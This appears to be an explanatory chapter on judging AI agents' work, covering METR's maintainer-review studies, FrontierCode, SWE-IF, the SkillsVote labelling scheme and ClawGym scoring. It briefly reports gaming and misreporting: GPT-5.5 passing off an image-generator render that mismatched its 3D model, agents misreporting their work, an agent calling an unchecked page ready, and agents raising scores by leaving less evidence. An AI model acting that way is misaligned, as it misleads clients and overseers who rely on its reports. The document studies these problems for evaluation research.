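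One project shows why a reviewer of visual work needs to see more than the finished picture. The client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive render, but had made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was untextured and misshapen, and didn't match the render. A reviewer who saw only the render might have accepted it.

Cases like this also limit automatic judges, even when they can compare an agent's work with a professional's. The center built a judge that opened both deliverables, and set its threshold so that its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did.

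Judging visual quality was easier for GPT-5 in the InfiniteWeb comparisons than it is for judges in the Remote Labor Index. In InfiniteWeb, the reference was a picture to copy, and a screenshot contained nearly everything GPT-5 needed. In the Remote Labor Index, the professional's work sets a standard of quality, and an equally good logo or bathroom design could look completely different. The judge has to decide whether a client would accept that difference, and often has to use professional software to see what the agent made.

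## What happens when tests and people judge the same code?

Code allows a direct comparison of the two judges because the same change can go through a project's tests and then to its maintainers, who decide what enters the project. A developer or an agent proposes the change in a pull request, and a maintainer either merges it or sends it back. Tests check whether the change works. A maintainer also has to consider whether people who edit the code later will understand it.

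### METR's first comparison

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis. One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji made of several characters. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, couldn't see the tests that came with the developers' solutions. METR excluded a few runs in which the agent found the developers' solution online.

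The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 randomly chosen runs, each from a different task, for five kinds of fault. None of the 15 was ready to merge.

| Fault | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Inadequate tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
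| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests were informative about core functionality (the first row), which was faulty in every run that failed them and in only one of the four that passed. The other rows look much the same in both columns, so passing was little evidence of good documentation or formatting. But with only four passing runs, a single run changes a figure by 25 percentage points, and zero mergeable results out of four is compatible with a true rate as high as about 60%.

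METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average, and at least 15 minutes in every case, to make a run that passed the tests mergeable. The average for all 15 runs was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 for the runs that failed. METR calls these estimates very rough, but they suggest that work can be unfit to merge and still be useful, since 26 minutes is about a third of the time the original developer took. Whether the agent saves time depends on how long someone takes to find the faults.

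Both projects have hundreds of contributors and enforce strict standards, so a small team might have accepted some of the same code for an internal tool. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, who might have decided differently.

### Maintainers review code that passed SWE-bench

For a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers to review changes to their own projects. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

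The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes by agents built on five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting code that maintainers would accept. It found hardly any such cases, so it assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. Correcting for the few exceptions gave similar results.

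The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally work. They didn't know which patches came from an agent, and they either approved each one or requested changes. Because several models had attempted the same issue, a maintainer might see it many times and become stricter or more lenient. METR tested for such a shift and found no sign of one.

### Golden patches and the 68% baseline

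Maintainers can also reject good work. To measure how often, METR mixed in 47 golden patches, which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them.

Most of the rejected golden patches must have been close to acceptable. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being mergeable, and about 85% of the golden patches scored at least 80 out of 100. Only about 15% scored lower, but the maintainers rejected 32%, so at least half of the rejected patches scored 80 or more. Some may have fallen short of standards the project adopted later, and others may have depended on a discussion the new reviewer hadn't seen.

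If work that was good enough for these projects has only a 68% chance of approval, an agent's raw approval rate makes it look worse than it is. METR therefore divides the agent's rate by the rate for golden patches. An agent with 34% of its changes approved gets

$$\frac{0.34}{0.68} = 0.50,$$

or 50% of the golden baseline. Test scores need no such adjustment, because every golden patch passes the tests.

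This adjustment uses the earlier formula for recovering a true success rate from an unreliable checker, with the maintainer as the checker, a false rejection rate $b$ of 0.32 and a false acceptance rate $a$ of zero. If maintainers also approved 10% of unacceptable changes, the same 34% would correspond to (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 41%. The adjustment could also be too small, because maintainers may have recognised some golden patches from the project's history and approved them for that reason. This would raise the baseline and lower the agents' adjusted scores.

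The baseline is also imprecise because it is based on 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so the agent in the example could be anywhere from 43% to 63% of the way to the standard of accepted human work.

### How large is the gap?

After this adjustment, the test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' approval rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply the averages behind them:

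| | Pass the tests | Approved by maintainers | Approved, relative to golden patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written changes, average of five models | 58% | 23% | 33% |
| Golden patches | 100% | 68% | 100% |

Maintainers approved about 39 of every 100 AI-written changes that passed the tests. After the adjustment, the figure is 58, so 42 fell short. METR summarizes this as "roughly half".

The uncertainty in the baseline also affects the size of the gap. A baseline of 54% would shrink the gap to about 15 points, and one of 80% would widen it to 29. The gap would disappear only if maintainers approved about 40% of golden patches, which is well outside the plausible range, so its existence is much better established than its size.

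The gap also varied between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn and 23.3 for Sphinx to 43.1 for pytest. This variation is too large to be chance, but one person reviewed all the pytest changes, so the larger gap there may reflect either stricter project standards or a stricter reviewer.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when the tests judged its code and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, so both numbers involve some extrapolation, but it would take a very large error to explain the difference.

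### Why did maintainers reject working code?

Maintainers could reject a change because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example needlessly long or inconsistent with the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without properly solving the problem. Claude 4 Opus won hardly any more approvals from maintainers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it still made progress, because many attempts that would once have failed the tests were now rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Claude models, a difference that a test-based leaderboard can't show.

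METR's data provide only weak evidence that agents are learning to pass tests faster than they are learning to satisfy maintainers. The adjusted approval rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the trend reverses.

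### Does the gap mean that agents can't write mergeable code?

METR's study gave each agent one attempt and no chance to respond to a maintainer's comments, whereas people usually revise their pull requests after feedback. The study therefore compares an agent's first draft with a person's finished work. An agent might have needed only a minute to fix a complaint about naming, and METR expects that better prompting could remove many of the quality problems.

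The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that normally run on every pull request, because the checks wouldn't run on the old versions of the code. They knew the changes had passed tests but had no report on style errors. This could have made them reject code that a formatting tool would have corrected, or miss a fault that a tool would have flagged. They reviewed the golden patches under the same conditions, so the adjustment removes at least part of the effect.

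In other respects METR was generous to the agents. It deleted leftover debugging files from their changes and told the maintainers not to object to missing tests. In the August study, all four runs that passed the projects' tests had inadequate tests of their own, so ordinary review might have produced a larger gap.

The models are also old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, and the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified has since reached 97%. If the 24.2-point gap applied to an agent with that score, a large share of its work would have to be rejected for quality alone, and METR has no data on whether this happens.

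Some rejections also resulted from broken code that better tests could have caught, not from reviewers' taste. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* rejected about 20% of the passing patches from leading agents. If the share was similar in METR's sample, broken functionality would account for nearly half of the 42 out of every 100 changes that fell short. This estimate is rough because the two samples came from different agents and projects.

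Task size probably explains much of the difference between METR's two results, none mergeable in August and 39% approved in March. The golden patches in the March study changed about 17 lines on average, while the human solutions in the August study averaged more than 500. An agent has more opportunities to break a convention in a longer change, and one serious breach can be enough for a rejection. The different treatment of missing tests can't be the whole explanation, because every August run had at least three of the five faults and would still have had at least two if the reviewers had ignored missing tests.

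### Turning preferences into instructions

If maintainers reject working code for its style, a team can write down its style rules and have a program check them. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models follow such rules and whether following them correlates with human approval. An earlier version appeared in October 2025 as *Vibe Checker*, named after "vibe coding", in which a person keeps asking a model for changes until the code feels right.

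The researchers started with more than 800 rules from Ruff, a program that inspects Python code without running it, and added some rules about the explanation that accompanies the code. They then removed overlapping and niche rules, along with most of those that a test model already followed almost every time. This left 30 kinds of instruction, each with a program that returns a pass or a fail. One limits line length to, say, 79 characters. Another allows each function at most two branches, which are points where the code can take different paths. Others prescribe a documentation format or a way of handling files.

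Zhong and colleagues added five instructions to each of about 2,200 existing programming problems and tested 31 models for both correctness and compliance. On the more practical of the two problem sets, the best model, Claude 4 Opus, followed individual instructions 85.6% of the time, but it followed all five only 46.75% of the time when it received them together. If following each instruction is independent of following the others, the chance of following all five is 0.856⁵, or 46%, almost exactly the observed figure. A model can therefore be fairly reliable on each rule and still break at least one in most of its work. This may partly explain why so few of METR's test-passing changes got through review, since a maintainer applies many rules at once.

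Although none of the instructions asked for different behaviour, they also reduced the number of practical problems that models solved. The number fell by an average of 5.76% when five instructions were given together and by 9.31% when they were given one at a time. A model asked to tidy up working code can break it, so the tests have to be run again afterwards.

To see whether compliance matters to people, Zhong and colleagues compared the models' scores with their ratings on LMArena, a public voting arena. The ratings for coding came from more than 800,000 votes. They combined the two scores as

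$$\text{combined score} = \alpha \cdot \text{IF} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{Func},$$

where IF is the rate of following a single added instruction, Func is the share of the original problems solved, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. On the practical problems, the combined score matched people's ratings best with $\alpha$ at 0.4 or 0.7, depending on whether the comparison used the ratings themselves or only the models' rank order. Instruction following alone predicted the rank order better than correctness alone. On contest-style algorithm problems, correctness was the better predictor.

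Part of the combined score's advantage comes from how its weight was chosen. Zhong and colleagues picked the weight that best fitted the votes from options that included 0 and 1, so the combined score couldn't do worse than either score alone. They report a clear margin but didn't test the chosen weight on new models. They also compared whole models, not individual votes. The visitors hadn't asked for 79-character lines and may not have noticed them. A model that follows formatting rules may win votes because it is also better at following visitors' requests.

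So the experiment supports the claim that correctness alone misses something people value, but it doesn't show that people value the 30 rules. Some of the rules are also crude measures of the quality they are meant to check. For example, an agent can meet a limit of two branches per function by splitting one simple decision across five functions, which makes the code harder to read. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that fixed checks can't capture elegance, maintainability or the design of an interface that other programs will use.

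### FrontierCode: grading by maintainers' criteria

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tries to cover those qualities too with its FrontierCode benchmark, which grades whether a maintainer would merge a change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria in advance for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. No maintainer reads the agents' work itself.

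Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the method, which the current version largely keeps. The agent gets a short description of the task and the project's general guidelines on testing and style. The grading then combines several kinds of check:

| What the check covers | How it works |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Tests run on the changed code |
| Behaviour, when solutions can differ widely | A language model adapts the tests or the code so that names and wording match, and then the tests run |
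| Existing features, build and style rules | The project's commands must finish without an error |
| The agent's own tests | They must fail on the original code |
| Scope | The change must stay within limits on files, size and sometimes location |
| Code quality | A language model compares the change with a written standard |

Adapting the tests avoids rejecting correct code over details such as function names, but the model may also adapt them to accept a real mistake. Running the agent's tests on the original code exposes tests that would pass whatever the agent did. But when the task is to add a new function, almost any test that calls it will fail on the old code, even one that checks nothing important.

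The task's author marks a criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop a maintainer from merging the change. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, up to 100%.

Such a criterion caught a fault in one task where the agent had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning that a program prints. Some warnings run over several lines, and Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the change failed.

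To test the criteria, each author tried to get a pass with deliberately bad work, then tried to write a good solution that the criteria would wrongly reject. Each also wrote four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores separated them. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower false acceptance rate than SWE-Bench Pro, although elsewhere in the same announcement the 81% also covers false rejections. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench.

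Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, draws on 55% more projects than version 1.1 and has 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the request leaves out but a careful developer would infer. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

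Such criteria resemble the SWE-bench tests that OpenAI judged unfair because they covered features missing from the description. Unlike with those tests, an agent is supposed to be able to work out FrontierCode's requirements from the request and the existing code, but someone has to decide in each case what a good developer would have worked out.

At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on FrontierCode 2.0, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. Kimi K3 had the lowest score of the eight models in Cognition's comparison, 17.7%. The same eight models had scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1. Version 2.0 changed both the tasks and the criteria, so it isn't clear which change widened the range of scores. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

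An agent's score sets a lower limit on the share of its changes that are mergeable by FrontierCode's standard, because a task with a blocking fault earns nothing and no task can earn more than full credit. For example, an agent that clears every blocker on 60% of the tasks, and earns 80% of the credit on those, scores 48%. Fable 5.2's changes were therefore mergeable at least 49.1% of the time, and probably more often.

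Results look similar on Senior SWE-bench, another benchmark that grades more than correctness. It also requires taste, and Snorkel AI lists four models tied for first place at 34.7%, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Missing checks or human judgement?

Two things could explain why maintainers reject code that passes tests. The project may have requirements that nobody has written checks for yet, so the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions should close as people add checks. Or maintainers may be using judgement that no set of checks could replace. METR's March figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap each explanation could account for.

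Maintainers rejected about 61 of every 100 AI-written changes that passed the tests. If the adjustment for golden patches is right, 42 of these fell short of the standard of accepted human work, and the other 19 met it. Those 19 rejections reflect the rate at which maintainers also rejected golden patches.

Many of the 42 probably had faults that a program could find. Some didn't work, and better tests would show that. Others broke conventions, and many conventions are easy to check. In the August study, three of the four passing runs had formatting, style-check or type errors, which ordinary tools detect in seconds. FrontierCode even checks something as specific as the use of `LOG_WARNING` in a long message.

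That example also shows the limits of this explanation. Few maintainers would have thought to forbid splitting a warning between two outputs before seeing an agent do it. Someone has to notice the problem in the code before anyone can write a check for it. Spending forty hours per task on checks is reasonable for a benchmark that will grade thousands of runs, but a maintainer with a single change to review would finish much sooner by reading it. Checks save effort mainly when the same rule applies to many changes.

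Agents don't always follow written rules, either. The models that Zhong and colleagues tested were given five instructions in plain words and usually broke at least one, but they weren't shown the checkers' results. An agent that can run the style check itself and read the errors should do better, which is a reason to turn a preference into a program as well as a written guideline.

The 19 rejections of acceptable work are harder to turn into checks. Golden patches had already passed every test and been approved by a maintainer, yet maintainers rejected about a third of them on a second review. If the reason was a newer standard, a check could enforce it, but if two maintainers want different things, a check can only enforce the preference of whoever writes it. METR's data can't separate these cases because the two scikit-learn maintainers divided the changes between them and never judged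 the same one.

Golden patches aren't a perfect standard. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because the audit found a case that the merged code handled badly. One audit found a security vulnerability in merged code. Some of the golden patches that METR's maintainers rejected may therefore have had real faults that the first reviewer missed, which would make those rejections correct.

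FrontierCode also involves much human judgement, although no person reviews the agent's work. A maintainer decided which faults are blockers and how much everything else counts. Lu and colleagues call the design of such criteria "inherently subjective". For code quality, the criterion is a plain-language description, and a model decides whether the code fits it.

Lu and colleagues say that any change meeting the criteria would win approval. Someone could test this by mixing AI-written changes that meet all the criteria with golden patches, then asking maintainers who hadn't written the criteria to review them without knowing which were which. If the approval rates were equal, the criteria would have captured the standard that maintainers share, and the remaining rejections would reflect differences between maintainers or faults in the golden patches. A lower rate for the AI-written changes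 would mean that reviewers still see something in the code that the criteria miss. Given METR's 68%, neither group is likely to come close to 100%.

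## How should a mixed task be split and labelled?

When a code change passes its tests but fails review, a single label of success or failure leaves out one of the two verdicts. The clinic's page has four goals, so one label would leave out even more. The alternative is to split the work into parts that each need only one judge.

In SkillsVote, the skill-library system that Liu and colleagues released in May 2026, a model searches the library before a task and gives the agent the few skills that seem relevant. After the task, a model splits the run into labelled subtasks, and the labels determine which lessons may enter the library.

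### Where to split

A subtask in SkillsVote has one goal, one main judge source and at most one linked skill. A new subtask begins when any of these changes. Running another command does not by itself start a new subtask, so twenty commands that get a database running can form one subtask.

Liu and colleagues chose this size because a whole run can mix good and bad work. For example, a run may contain a good method for starting a database and a bad repair of a bug, and a single verdict would apply to both. They did not split runs into single commands because a command rarely contains anything another agent could reuse.

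The labelling model's instructions give two examples of a split. When an agent builds a web page, making it run locally is one subtask, because a successful build and launch can settle it. Making the page look better is another, because that usually depends on a person's judgement. When an agent writes code to train a model, the environment can show whether the code runs. Whether the code produces a meaningfully stronger model is a separate question. Model strength can be measured, but a training run that finishes without errors doesn't measure it, so the answer may stay uncertain without a trusted benchmark.

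Splitting a task is harder when its parts affect each other. A new colour scheme can make an error message unreadable, and a larger heading can push a button off the screen. SkillsVote labels each subtask by its final state, so a subtask still counts as a success if the agent makes an early mistake and later fixes it. But that rule alone won't reveal that work on one subtask damaged another. Someone has to rerun the earlier checks on the finished version to find such damage.

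After the agent has stopped and the benchmark's hidden tests have run, SkillsVote reopens a copy of the agent's session and requests the labels there, so the model that did the work also labels it. Liu and colleagues prefer this to using a summary because commercial models often encrypt their reasoning, and only a resumed session preserves it. However, agents often misreport their own work.

The hidden tests are a partial safeguard. If the library grows during the benchmark, the labelling model receives the number of hidden tests that passed and failed. If Liu and colleagues build the library beforehand from other tasks, the model also has access to the reference solution, the tests and their output.

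### Three kinds of uncertainty

SkillsVote has eleven outcome labels. Three are for success and record whether a skill helped. Five are for failure and name the main cause: the skill, the agent, the agent's machine, an outside service, or an environmental fault of unknown origin. The other three are for uncertainty and record what evidence is missing.

| Reason for the uncertain label | Example | What could settle it |
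|---|---|---|
| The goal needs a person's judgement, and nobody has given it | A new colour scheme | A review by the client |
| Environment feedback exists but doesn't cover the whole goal | A form that someone has tested with one valid address | Tests of the other cases |
| There is no evidence either way, and the answer isn't obvious | New instructions that nobody has tried | A check, or a person to follow them |

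The distinction is useful because each kind of uncertainty calls for a different next step. Finding out whether a form accepts a surname with an apostrophe takes a test rather than a designer's opinion, while finding out whether a client likes a colour means asking the client rather than running more tests.

### A run on NodeBB

One of the runs that Liu and colleagues describe illustrates the labels. The agent had to let outside programs issue, accept and reject group invitations in NodeBB, a program for running online forums. It wrote a script that starts NodeBB, logs in and sends these requests. The script first failed because Redis, the database it needed, wasn't running, so the agent started Redis. It then added the new functions, updated the web client and the API documentation, and changed how NodeBB reports errors. The script passed, and the code then passed 421 of 427 hidden test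 cases.

| Subtask | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Find the existing invitation code | Success |
| Write a script to test the new functions | Success, with help from a skill |
| Add the functions | Success |
| Update the web client and the documentation | Uncertain, no judge |
| Return the right error codes and messages | Success |
| Pass all the hidden tests | Failure, because of the agent |

A single label for this run would have been "failure", which would have hidden a sound method for testing NodeBB.

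The uncertain subtask had no judge because the agent's script sent its requests directly to the server instead of through the web client. But a program could have clicked the client's invitation button or compared the documentation with the new functions. The subtask was therefore labelled uncertain because nobody ran these checks, not because environment feedback couldn't have covered it.

The success label for the error codes is more doubtful. The agent noticed that a forbidden request returned the wrong code and a translated message. It changed code that other parts of the API also use, and its script then passed. But the labelling model suggested that changes to error codes and translation across the whole API might have caused the six failures. The agent's script tested only invitations, so it couldn't rule this out. Under SkillsVote's definitions, "environment evidence inconclusive"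 would have been a better label.

Liu and colleagues also tell the model that the subtasks can't all be successes if the task failed. Here the model listed "pass all the hidden tests" as a separate subtask and marked it as the failure. This satisfies the rule but doesn't locate the fault, which was probably in one of the subtasks labelled successful or uncertain.

### Why only successes can change the library

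When a subtask succeeds and yields a reusable lesson, SkillsVote merges the lesson with similar ones, then edits an existing skill, creates a new one or does nothing. After the NodeBB run, it edited a skill to recommend the project's own login tools and explain how to start Redis. A failed run can therefore still contribute a sound lesson. The doubtful subtask about error codes also met both conditions. Liu and colleagues show no edit based on it, but their rule would have allowed one.

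The rule is cautious because a skill outlasts the run that produced it, so a wrong lesson can mislead every later agent that reads it. That can do more harm than a wrong benchmark verdict, which changes one result. Failures are also harder to learn from, because they show that one approach didn't work but not what would.

This cautious rule keeps lessons about taste out of the library. No person reviews the runs in these benchmarks, so any subtask that depends on taste stays uncertain. After a hundred web pages, the library might contain good advice on builds and forms but none on design. The rule also delays corrections. If an agent fails because a skill misled it, SkillsVote records the skill as the cause but corrects it only after an agent finds a better method and succeeds.

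Other studies support filtering new skills in some way. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), libraries that check new skills usually do better than those that accept whatever an agent proposes. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), letting a library grow without a filter was worse than leaving it unchanged. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a system that accepts only strongly verified successes, and its skills raised pass rates by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points. The gains were largest on tasks that the agent supplying the skills had already solved.

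It is less clear that the filter must require success. *FlowEvo* (2026) tested this on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Dropping the requirement that a run succeed lowered the success rate from 85.6% to 84.1%, and reversing 20% of the pass and fail labels lowered it to 83.8%. Neither change was statistically significant. However, FlowEvo also tests skills while agents are using them, which catches harmful ones that a loose filter lets in, so a system without that later test has more reason to filter strictly.

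Failures can help correct skills, too. In *Skill-V* (2026), failed runs reveal skills that agents apply too widely and strategies that are missing, while successful runs reveal limits that are too strict. The full system reached a success rate of 95.30%, compared with 67.2% when only failed runs could prompt a revision. This gap is evidence against learning from failures alone, and also suggests that SkillsVote discards useful information.

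A lesson can be unsafe even if it comes from a task labelled a success. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that every method they tested, including SkillsVote, saved unsafe procedures after agents completed harmful tasks.

### Do the labels improve results?

Liu and colleagues tested SkillsVote on two benchmarks with three models, comparing it with using no library and with the simpler method of turning every completed run into a skill. The libraries started empty and grew during the benchmark. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

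| Benchmark and model | No library | Simpler method | SkillsVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.2 | 51.1 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 mini | 51.7 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 80.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 50.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 mini | 46.9 | 49.2 | 49.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 55.8 | 59.6 |

Agents scored higher with SkillsVote than with no library in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. Any one of these gains could be luck, especially on SWE-Bench Pro, where each agent attempted each task once. But if the library made no difference, all six comparisons would show a gain only about 1 time in 64.

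With SkillsVote, GPT-5.2 solved about 20 more tasks on SWE-Bench Pro. NodeBB accounted for 11 of them, although it supplies only 44 of the 731 tasks. Advice on starting Redis may have helped, because an agent has to run the program to test its changes. But GPT-5.4 mini gained nothing on NodeBB.

SkillsVote beat the simpler method five times and tied once, but no experiment isolates the effect of the labels. Such an experiment would change only the labels in SkillsVote, for instance by letting uncertain subtasks into the library.

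Results also depend on which skills the agent is shown. On the hard tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, showing the agent the whole library raised the score by an average of 3.3 points through tasks that improved and lowered it by 6.7 through tasks that got worse. When a model chose the skills, the gains and losses were both 6.0 points.

The largest improvements came from a library that Liu and colleagues built beforehand from 48 tasks in a related benchmark. It raised GPT-5.2's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 7.8 points and GPT-5.4 mini's by 5.8. Better labels may explain part of the improvement, because the labelling model could read the reference solutions and tests for those 48 tasks. But the agents also started their first task with a full library, which may have helped too.

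Liu and colleagues' example of this library's value is weaker than it looks. An agent with a skill for the Apache web server set up a site that published whatever users uploaded through Git, a version-control program. The agent without the skill couldn't install Git to test its version properly, because another process had locked the package manager. Under SkillsVote's own labels, the cause would be the agent's machine, not a missing skill.

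### When the hidden tests are wrong

Liu and colleagues tell the labelling model to assume that a trusted checker covers every relevant case. That is a poor assumption for SWE-Bench Pro, because OpenAI judged about 30% of its public tasks broken.

If the tests reject correct work, the labelling model has to find a failed subtask where there may be none. None of the five failure labels means that the checker was wrong, so the model has to attribute the failure to the skill, the agent or the environment. The library may miss a useful lesson, but it doesn't get worse. If the tests accept incomplete work, the test result supports labelling every subtask a success, and a bad lesson can enter the library.

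Three models attempted each of the 20 tasks from Tutanota, an email program, under five settings, and none of the 300 attempts passed. A fault in the tests or their setup seems more likely than 20 tasks that were all too hard, because GPT-5.5 solved at least 35% of the tasks in every other project.

Letting the model question the checker would help when the model has a specific reason, such as a requirement that no test covers. But while the library is growing during a benchmark, the model receives only the number of passes and failures. It would need at least a description of each test to find requirements that the tests don't cover.

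### Labels for the clinic's page

Suppose the clinic's page built successfully before the agent last changed the colours, and the agent looked at it only in a desktop window. The database is empty, and nobody at the clinic has seen the page.

| Goal | Evidence when the agent stops | Judge source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page builds without errors | A successful build of an earlier version | Environment | Uncertain, evidence inconclusive |
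| The form stores a record | None | None | Uncertain, no judge |
| The page works on a phone | A view of the page at desktop width | Environment | Uncertain, evidence inconclusive |
| The page looks trustworthy | None | Human | Uncertain, human judgement missing |

The agent reported that the page was ready, but none of the four goals has enough evidence for a success label. A developer can settle three of them in a few minutes. The build succeeds again. When the developer submits the form, a test patient appears in the database, so that goal is now a success with the environment as its judge source. At phone width, the Submit button is beyond the edge of the screen, so the phone goal is a failure.

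"Works on a phone" may need to be split further. A program can find a button that is off the screen, but a person has to judge whether the form is comfortable to fill in with one thumb.

The clinic needs all four goals met, so one failure fails the page. If nothing had failed but the design still needed review, the whole page would be uncertain. The manager doesn't have to judge the design while the button is off the screen, and the repair may change the design.

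### Weighted sums and gates

A benchmark or a training run often needs a number for the whole task, which means combining the separate verdicts. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGym*, do this for agents that work with files and tools on a user's computer. Programs check objective requirements, such as the values in a report, and the share of checks that pass is the code score. A language model, GPT-5.4, scores qualities such as tone and clarity from 0 to 1. In tasks that need both, the total is

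$$S = \lambda\, s_{\text{code}} + (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{quality}},$$

with $\lambda = 0.7$. Of the benchmark's 200 tasks, 44 use this formula and the other 156 use the code score alone.

A weighted sum lets a good appearance make up for broken function. For example, a plain page might pass every functional check and get 0.3 for appearance, while a handsome page passes half the checks and gets 1.0. The clinic would want the plain page because patients can use it to sign up, but with equal weights the handsome page wins. A gate avoids this by giving zero to any page that fails a required functional check and applying the weighted sum only to the rest.

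| Page | Function | Appearance | Equal weights | ClawGym's weights | Gate, then equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and working | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Handsome and broken | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0 |

Bai and colleagues give function enough weight for the plain page to win, which in this example takes a weight above about 0.58. But a handsome page that passes 80% of the functional checks would score 0.86 with ClawGym's weights and beat the plain page again. If the checks it fails include storing the patient's details, the page is useless to the clinic.

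In *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026), a skill may enter the library only if it has a valid format, does not reduce performance on held-out tasks and passes a language model's review, so an excellent review can't compensate for worse performance.

A checker's mistakes affect scores more in a gate than in a weighted sum. If a page has to pass ten checks, and each wrongly rejects 2% of good pages independently of the others, the gate gives zero to about 18% of good pages. In a weighted sum, one wrong rejection would lower a page's score by only a few points. A gate should therefore contain only the most important checks, and those checks need to be accurate.

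A strict gate may also be the wrong way to choose training examples. Bai and colleagues trained models on runs that scored above a threshold. They tried thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 and got the best results at 0.5. They suggest that stricter thresholds removed imperfect runs in which the agent had recovered usefully from an error. A run that produced a page with a broken form may therefore still be useful for training, even though the page shouldn't go online.

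When nobody has judged the appearance, neither method has an appearance score to use. The evaluator can instead calculate each page's total using the lowest and highest possible appearance scores. With ClawGym's weights, the working page would score between 0.70 and 1.00 and the broken one between 0.35 and 0.65, so the working page scores higher whatever a reviewer would say. With equal weights, the ranges are 0.50 to 1.00 and 0.25 to 0.75, which overlap, so the result depends on the missing review.

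### Uncertain runs in a success rate

The same approach works for a set of runs. If an agent has $S$ successes, $F$ failures and $U$ uncertain runs, its success rate lies between

$$\frac{S}{S+F+U} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{S+U}{S+F+U}.$$

With 60 successes, 25 failures and 15 uncertain runs, the success rate is between 60% and 75%. Settling each uncertain run narrows the range by one percentage point.

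Dropping the 15 uncertain runs and reporting 60 out of 85, or 71%, assumes that the uncertain runs succeed as often as the others, which would mean 10 or 11 successes among them. That assumption could easily be wrong, because long and unusual tasks may be harder both to do and to check. If only five of the uncertain runs succeeded, the true rate would be 65%.

Dropping uncertain runs can also change which agent looks better. Suppose a second agent has 66 successes, 30 failures and 4 uncertain runs. Its success rate is between 66% and 70%, and it scores 69% without the uncertain runs. The first agent appears slightly ahead at 71%, although its true rate could be as low as 60%. An agent could also raise its score by leaving less evidence. If 10 of the first agent's 25 failures became uncertain, its score would rise from 71% to 80% without any improvement in its work. The lower bound would stay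 at 60%, so it is the safer figure for deciding whether to rely on an agent.

These bounds cover only the missing verdicts. With 100 runs, chance adds roughly another 10 points of uncertainty in each direction, and wrong verdicts among the other 85 runs would add more.

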